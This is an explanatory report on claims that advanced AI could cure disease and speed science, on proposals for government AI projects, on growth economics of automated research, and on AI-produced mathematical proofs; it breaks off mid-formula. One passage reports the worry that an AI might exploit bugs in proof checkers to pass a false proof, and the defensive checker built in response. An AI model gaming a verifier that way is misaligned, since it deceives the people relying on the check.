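# Whether AI Could Solve Major Global Problems, and the Case for a Government-Funded Superhuman AI Project

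## What is claimed for advanced AI, and what a government project would be

The heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, together with some officials and researchers, say that advanced AI could cure most diseases, make energy clean and cheap, and speed up science. Some people add that a government should pay to build AI that outperforms humans, so that these benefits arrive sooner or reach more people.

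The best-known statement of the hope is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei mainly predicts that AI will let biology and medicine advance as much in 5 to 10 years as they would have in 50 to 100 years with human biologists alone. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and bases it on a guess that much more intelligence would raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold.

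Amodei's essay covers five fields: physical health, neuroscience and mental health, poverty and economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He guesses that AI would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, extend the human lifespan to about 150 years, and make most mental illness curable. He is less sure about effects outside the laboratory. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario", and thinks perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. He sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy or peace, and has no settled answer to how people would earn a living once AI does nearly everything more cheaply.

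Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and concedes in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. His public statements since then are not fully consistent. At an Anthropic event on June 30, 2026, he said he did not expect the compression within two years and that it might be a decade away, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, in *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Financial Express reported in *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Read literally, the two statements imply that the diseases would disappear at about the time the compression that ends them might begin.

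Other company leaders make similar predictions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an April 2025 television interview that the end of all disease was "within reach", perhaps within a decade or so (Mint, *AI could cure all disease in a decade, says Google DeepMind CEO*).

### Powerful AI, AGI and superhuman AI

Amodei's 5 to 10 years do not run from 2024. They start when "powerful AI" exists, and Amodei defines that by a list of properties:

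- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including the internet, and can order materials or direct experiments.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification where it needs to.
- It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
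- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or as a team.

The essay summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, adding that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be much further off.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Proposals for government projects often use "AGI" to mean superhuman AI. Powerful AI in Amodei's sense is already close to superhuman AI, but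 he puts less emphasis on self-improvement. He assumes that AI will probably go on to build better AI, but that this will matter less than one might imagine, because experiments, data and the physical world will slow science however intelligent the systems become. People who expect the first builder of superhuman AI to dominate everyone else assume that self-improvement matters a great deal.

### Three claims that need separate tests

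The argument that AI could solve global problems, and that a government should fund a project to build it, contains three claims. The first is that AI speeds up research. The second is that faster research solves the problems, meaning that fewer people fall ill or clean energy gets cheaper. The third is that a government project would deliver more of these benefits, or spread them more widely, than private development does.

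Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. AI could produce many good ideas for drugs that then wait years for a trial. Or it could end diseases without a government project, because companies had strong reasons to build the same systems anyway. Amodei's essay argues for the first claim at length and for the second with many qualifications, but not for the third. It describes the development of AI, and many of its benefits, as the product of "powerful market forces". Amodei does want public effort to get treatments to poor countries and to build a coalition of democracies that would stay ahead of its rivals.

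Speed has value in itself, provided the later steps work. Amodei's father died of hepatitis C only a few years before drugs appeared that cure around 95% of patients, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

### From an idea to a benefit

Between a scientific idea and a benefit to anybody lies a chain of steps. The steps overlap in practice, and their order varies, but a malaria vaccine and a new design of nuclear reactor both have to get through something like this:

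| Step | Malaria vaccine | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Choose which part of the parasite the immune system should learn to recognise | Choose the fuel, the coolant and the layout of the core |
| Test | Try the vaccine in cells, in animals and then in people | Expose materials to heat and radiation and see how they age |
| Scale-up | Move from laboratory batches to thousands of identical doses | Build a demonstration plant |
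| Approval | Persuade a medicines regulator that it is safe and works | Obtain a licence for the design and the site |
| Production | Fill millions of vials | Make the components and construct the plants |
| Distribution | Reach remote villages, and parents who may have doubts | Connect to the grid and sell power at a price people will pay |

AI can do much of the work in the first row at a computer. Most of the rest happens in the physical world or depends on other people's decisions. A weak link is a step that stays slow or scarce and so limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

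Testing is the likely bottleneck for new medicines. In NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, drug company leaders said that a drug takes 10 to 12 years to develop, and that laboratory, animal and human testing and regulatory review fill most of that time. One of them, Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed the AI companies' timelines as "complete BS". Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a working drug on its own. This is a reason to doubt Amodei's forecast but does not refute it, because Vertex could only try existing tools and he is forecasting systems that do not exist yet. The time needed for testing would limit both current and future systems.

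Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. When a treatment works very well, the evidence comes quickly, as it did for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months. If AI finds drugs with large effects, he argues, a delay of about a year per drug still allows a transformation in 5 to 10 years, because many drugs can go through at once. This is a serious argument, but it requires AI to find better drugs, not just more ordinary ones. It also does not cover the years of work before a trial. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of Novo Nordisk was among the scientists who spent more than three decades turning the biology of the hormone GLP-1 into the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy.

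Malaria also shows how a good idea in research can make delivery easier. Eradication is hard partly because patients need treatment each time they catch the disease. A vaccine that people take only once would make the logistics much simpler, though somebody would still have to pay for it and deliver it. Amodei notes that researchers are developing such vaccines.

A new reactor faces different obstacles. Amodei lists nuclear power among technologies that work well technically but have had much less impact than they could because of regulation or misplaced fears. People mostly decide individually whether to take a medicine, while nuclear power depends on collective political decisions. An AI's design for a better reactor would not by itself win a vote or a planning dispute, although a clearly cheaper and safer design might make both easier to win. The same advance in research could therefore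 bring results faster in medicine than in energy.

### Four kinds of government project

People use the phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI" for several different things. The research group Epoch AI, in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, found three features behind most uses: the US government starts the project, it pools the computing power of private companies, and spending reaches a share of the economy similar to the Manhattan Project's or the Apollo programme's at their peaks. The list does not include secrecy, which was central to the original project.

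A secret national project is the closest match to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted one in 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He draws a comparison with the nuclear physicists whose warnings were mocked until results convinced most of their colleagues, and then the government. The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* summarises his prediction as the national security state taking over AI research and the major data centres and locking down their secrets in a race against China. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI in November 2024.

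An open national project would be modelled on the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in full public view. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, proposes this instead of the Manhattan model, which it describes as too narrow for a competition that involves the whole of society.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, is the template for an international project. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European version, arguing that no single European government or company can afford the investment that competitive general-purpose models need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes several plans for a CERN for AI: one that would train the most capable models, one that would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and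 one that would study only safety.

An AI-for-science programme spends public money on applying AI to research problems and does not have to build the most capable general model. The US Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and links national laboratories, companies and universities, is a programme of this kind, although press reports compare it to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" as a task force under four officials with no statutory authority, so it fits none of the four descriptions.

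The choice among these matters for the third claim because they affect private AI developers differently. A government could create a national project by nationalising AI companies, setting up its own laboratory or forming a partnership with industry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a successful project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development elsewhere. Such a project replaces private developers, whereas an AI-for-science programme leaves them in place and becomes one of their customers. The motives also differ, since Aschenbrenner's reasoning is based on military competition, with better medicine as a by-product.

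The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative to both a state project and companies left to themselves. Corporations would develop AGI under a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries. He argues that this would be more practical than the Manhattan or CERN models, especially if AGI is near.

### Where AI stands, and what different evidence can settle

In December 2026 AI has some of the abilities in Amodei's definition. It proves previously unproven mathematical theorems, and in August Fist, Khan and colleagues judged it superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Biology has changed less. Anthropic wrote in March that the early stages of the compression were becoming visible, for instance in computational analyses that one researcher can now run in place of a team. But in July Amodei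 told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. Better models would directly remove only the first of these obstacles.

No single kind of evidence bears on all three claims. A recorded discovery proves that AI can do a piece of research, but doesn't show how often this happens or whether people would soon have made the discovery anyway. Randomised trials address that last question by comparing people who had the AI with similar people who did not, but each trial covers only one task in one setting. Finding out whether faster research leads to treatments requires following AI-designed drugs through human trials. In energy, a saving measured after installation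 is stronger evidence than one calculated from assumptions about adoption. Statistics on science and software would show a large, general speed-up but could easily miss a small or recent one.

All of that concerns existing AI. For future systems, the evidence consists of economic models of how fast the whole process could go if AI took over some of its steps, and forecasts, which are only as good as the judgement behind them. There is no direct evidence on the third claim, because no government has built superhuman AI. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier state research programmes, most of which had a much narrower goal.

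## What economic theory says about faster research

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as a kind of production: people and equipment go in, and new ideas come out. The standard equation goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. A common way to write it is:

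Ȧ = q × R^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, or roughly the level of technology.
- Ȧ, with a dot, is what research adds to that stock each year.
- R is research effort, and q is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive value means that earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists. A negative value means that researchers have already found the easy ideas.

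The growth rate of technology is Ȧ divided by A. If φ is below 1, that rate falls as technology advances, unless research effort keeps rising. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors found this pattern in 2020 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress has required more and more research, so research productivity, the progress per unit of effort, has fallen.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) take the values λ = 1 and φ = −2 from that work. With these values, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. Once technology has doubled, sustaining the same growth rate takes eight times the original effort. If all the effort comes from people, long-run growth depends on population growth. The model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) has the same result.

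How far research productivity has fallen depends partly on whether growth is measured as a percentage or as an absolute amount. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that the amount US productivity gains each year does not increase as productivity rises. If so, researchers should not be expected to sustain a constant percentage growth rate. Their productivity would still have fallen, because more of them now produce a similar yearly gain, but by less than the percentage measure implies.

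### Automated researchers in the equation

An AI system that can do a researcher's job adds to research effort, R, as a person would, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Research effort would then no longer depend on how many people there are.

A large one-off increase in research effort speeds up progress much more at first than it does later. Suppose that technology is growing by 1% a year and that AI multiplies research effort by ten, the same factor as Amodei's guess for the rate of biological discovery. With Jones and Tonetti's values, growth jumps to 10% a year and then declines, because researchers also use up the easier ideas faster. If effort stays at its new level, 50 years of progress at the old 1% rate take about 12 years, but 100 years of it take more than 60. If effort keeps growing by 3% a year after the jump, those times fall to about 10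 and 35 years.

This illustration uses values for the whole economy, and biology may differ. Still, it suggests that a tenfold increase in research effort would give roughly the modest end of Amodei's prediction, 50 years of progress in 10. The ambitious end, 100 years in 5 or 10, would require research effort to keep multiplying, or the difficulty of finding new ideas to grow more slowly than it has so far.

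Counting an AI as one more researcher also assumes that it can do the whole job. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) divide research into tasks and let AI do a share of them. In their equation, if AI does half the tasks, ten times as much AI work yields only about three times as much research. Even that gain assumes more AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. If it can't, the gain is smaller, and adding more AI work eventually stops increasing research.

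In their model, AI can also eventually discourage radical innovation, which is a less obvious problem. Firms choose between combining distant ideas, which is risky but can produce radical innovations, and combining similar ones. Under some conditions, AI encourages radical work at first, but once it does enough of the research, competitors overtake each innovation so quickly that firms prefer small, safe steps. This result is theoretical, but it matters for medicine because Amodei's answer to slow clinical trials depends on radically better drugs.

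Even perfect AI researchers might get in each other's way. Standard models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds progress up by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, since extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. The paper still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

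### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei approaches the same problem without equations. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field, if everything else stayed the same. Amodei proposes asking similarly how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and what limits the task once intelligence is plentiful. He names five limiting factors.

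One limit on faster research is the speed of the physical world. McCarty gives examples in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, but human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

Another is data. Biologists often have many measurements but few that isolate the effect they care about. Most methods for studying the molecules in a cell capture a single moment, so researchers don't see how the cell changes over time.

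Some systems are also so complex that even a very clever person would find them hard to predict. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its genes have unknown functions. McCarty notes that the only reliable way to tell whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli* is to try it.

The other two factors are human constraints and the laws of physics. Human constraints include laws, trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei treats physical law as the only absolute limit; intelligence cannot make a signal travel faster than light, for example. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other four factors over time, though not to remove them completely.

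McCarty shares much of Amodei's hope but thinks many of today's bottlenecks in biology are physical, not computational. Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse, had a laboratory project that kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. The team took six months to find the leak. To find it, a laboratory robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

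Money is a constraint too. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Encoding a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. If an AI designed 10,000 such proteins in an afternoon, the DNA needed to test them would cost around $3 million.

### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti build a model of a whole economy around limits of this sort. Output in their model requires many tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation means that machines have become cheap enough at a task for firms to switch. Ignoring the weights that make some tasks more important than others, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ, like this:

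Y = (sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The important parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent on each task is negative, so as machines get better at a task, its term shrinks toward zero. Output then rises only to a limit set by the remaining tasks.

Jones (2026) uses computers to explain the intuition in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. We each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a grid of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

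Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and give two reasons for a value below 1. First, most studies of how easily machines replace labour find an elasticity below 1, and in this model those estimates are an upper limit on σ. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if cheap computing can't replace the other things they need.

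Their best-known calculation imagines that AI makes software infinitely cheap. If the automated tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else (σ) is 0.5, infinite software would make the economy about 2% richer. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, the gain would be about 0.9%.

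This formula rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. It holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people and machines that used to produce software do nothing afterwards. In reality many of them would move to other work. If they were equally useful everywhere else, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gains would be larger:

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of the economy | σ | Gain if freed workers and machines stay idle | Gain if all of them move to other tasks |
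|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| Software | 2% | 0.3 | 0.9% | 3% |
| Cognitive work | One third | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work | One third | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Cognitive work | One half | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

The assumption matters little for software, where even a 4% gain is small, but a great deal for cognitive work. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the version of Jones's article published in summer 2026 gives a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, assuming that labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula produces this number if σ is 0.2 and the freed workers stay idle. The right-hand column is too optimistic, because redundant programmers would not immediately become good electricians or nurses, but the true gain would probably be well above 19%.

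### How growth could accelerate slowly

The software calculation also leaves out any effect on new ideas, as Jones and Tonetti said in a January 2026 presentation. Their full model includes this effect. In that model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output funds more research. They call this a flywheel. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

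In the gradual version, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. This figure changes as the authors revise their work. It was 19% in January and 15% in a talk Jones gave in May.

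In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe. This scenario isn't fitted to the present economy. Its growth is already 4.2% a year when the simulation starts, while the US average over the past 150 years is about 2%.

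Suppose machines do 95% of tasks infinitely well and people do the other 5% forever. With a σ of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient overnight and rewiring an old building.

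The numbers used here are less reliable than the equations. Nobody has good records of which tasks US firms automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. They call the result a "heroic measurement". If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lowest estimate of the gap between machines and people in US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

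Even a modest effect on national income could come with a large effect on people's lives. Conversable Economist points out that better health or clean energy could matter more for wellbeing than total output does. A cure for a rare disease, for example, barely changes the size of the economy. Jones warns that weak links can also increase risks. If one broken link stops the whole chain, an attacker using AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

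### An illustrative drug timeline

The same logic applies to a single project. Suppose a hypothetical new drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test and approve, 12 years in all. AI then makes discovery ten times faster.

| | Discovery | Testing and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.43 times |
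| Instant discovery | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Both stages ten times faster | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 10 times |

Making discovery ten times faster speeds up the whole process by less than half, and even instant discovery would add little more. To make the whole process ten times faster, testing would also have to take a tenth of the time, less than 10 months instead of 8 years.

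AI could increase the number of new drugs even if each one still took 8.4 years. If AI found ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals could find enough patients and staff to test them, ten times as many drugs would reach patients after that initial delay. Better candidates would also help, because companies spend much of their testing time and money on trials that fail.

Research steps that must happen in sequence are harder to speed up. Researchers use what they learn from how one drug works in patients to design the next. A century has room for about eight successive 12-year rounds, but a decade has room for only one, even at 8.4 years. This comparison overstates the problem, because scientists can learn a lot from early trials and laboratory work before a drug is approved, but it is a reason to doubt that faster discovery alone could fit a century of medical progress into ten years.

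### Can AI remove the weak links?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, start from similar assumptions but find that growth can become explosive. Ideas get harder to find in their model too, but it has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better AI software could help engineers design better chips, which could then run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

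In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Adding bottlenecks does not change the result, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Both groups of economists think that growth could explode, and they disagree mainly about when. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation spreads at historical speeds. Davidson and colleagues start from fully automated software research and work out what follows. Someone who believes in weak links would doubt their condition that automation spreads fast enough.

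Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, try to measure whether the feedback within AI research is already strong enough for progress to speed up by itself, with no extra people or computers. They calculate that this would happen if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' general ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Their calculation, from September 2026, is a rough one based on how much AI engineers reportedly gain from using AI, and they stress how uncertain it is.

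Even if AI began to accelerate its own progress, it might improve mostly at the narrow skills used in AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad skills needed in the rest of the economy. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth on its own, but that machines able to do all production work, including building more machines, would raise growth dramatically.

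Other critics accept Jones and Tonetti's framework but dispute its numbers and simplifications. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, while companies have strong reasons to aim research at their bottlenecks. AI could also change λ and φ themselves by helping scientists find earlier work and choose better experiments. And AI that works like an employee might need its own term in the equation, since its numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

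Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, objects that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. He expects robots that can do most physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. If he is right about the robots, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce very fast growth. Robots would do less to shorten the drug timeline, however, because part of a trial is spent waiting for patients to get better or worse, and extra labour can't shorten that wait.

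The most ambitious reply is that AI would work on the weak links directly. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in which automated AI engineers solve all the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything else. Aschenbrenner allows that robotics may take longer and that society may choose to slow things down in medicine or law.

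Biology offers some concrete ways to try this. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* in routine work with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy genes without living cells. A further hundredfold fall in the price of DNA would make many experiments cheaper. The most valuable tool might be a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments. To build one, biologists would first need to run slow experiments to get much better data from real cells.

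AI could probably ease many bottlenecks in laboratories this way, but it can do less about those that depend on human bodies or on other people's consent. Better early signs of whether a drug works could make it safe for regulators to accept shorter trials, but someone would first have to show that those signs predict what happens to patients years later.

### Facts that would favour each side

Several measurements could help to settle the disagreement over the next few years:

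| Measurement | Latest estimate | Favours slow change | Favours fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year | About 1.7% in US business, about 4% in the computer industry | It stays below 2% | It rises towards 4% across the economy |
| Share of US business income that goes to computers | 3.0% | It keeps falling as computing gets cheaper | It rises even as computing gets cheaper |
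| Gain in AI research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 9% | It stays below 15% | It passes 15% |
| Time from a drug's first human trial to its approval | Varies by drug | It stays the same while discovery gets faster | It shrinks along with discovery |

The pace of automation is the most informative of these for Jones and Tonetti's model, but it is also one of the hardest to measure. In their approximate formula, growth becomes explosive once machines take over more than about 1.75% of people's remaining tasks each year. The historical estimate of 1.7% is so close to that threshold that the true rate could be on either side of it if ChatGPT's answers are even slightly wrong.

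If weak links limit the economy, pay should rise for people who do the tasks that AI has not taken over. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are now more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. If pay for laboratory technicians and trial staff fell while AI was producing many more drug candidates, that would be evidence against the theory.

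AI companies could settle part of the question by publishing data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Total economic output will for some time be a poor guide to whether growth will eventually explode. Growth of 6% or more around 2030 would strongly support the fast scenario, while ordinary growth would count against it but not rule out a later explosion. In the gradual version of Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which people always do some of the work.

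## Discoveries already made with AI

Recorded discoveries are more direct evidence than an economic model, though each is only a single case. The strongest are in mathematics, where AI solved several famous problems in the second half of 2026. Laboratory discoveries are more modest.

### Four mathematical proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the answer is yes. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and speeds up without limit, though its energy stays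 finite.

A team of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, found the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they worked. On September 1, the company assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it doesn't.

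About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to solve a related problem involving fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages. An OpenAI researcher estimated in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the whole effort cost several million dollars in computing.

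Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verifying it. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

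In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the AI proof covers every dimension. The models found the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle around.

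On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science from 1979. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but the determinant is easy to compute even for large grids. The proofs show that no efficient method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independent checkers.

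The most famous of the four is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on November 20 after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

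This proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Volunteers checked it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that they confirmed that Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the fastest of these checkers took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80.

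AI models found a number of bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but built a new checker called con-leche in response to the worry. Con-leche, the checker that needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

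A computer check can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A Cambridge team later found that the paper and the Lean code do not match. The team's leader thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Alpöge does not yet understand all of his own proof. Mathematicians mostly value proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, so much of the work on these results is still to be done.

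### Cheap checking

Mathematics may have moved first because a proof is easier to check than a medicine or a material. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to science as a whole, arguing that testing becomes the bottleneck as AI makes new ideas almost effortless to produce.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. If generating an idea costs g, checking it costs c, and a share p of ideas turn out to be right, then each correct idea costs

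(g + c) / p

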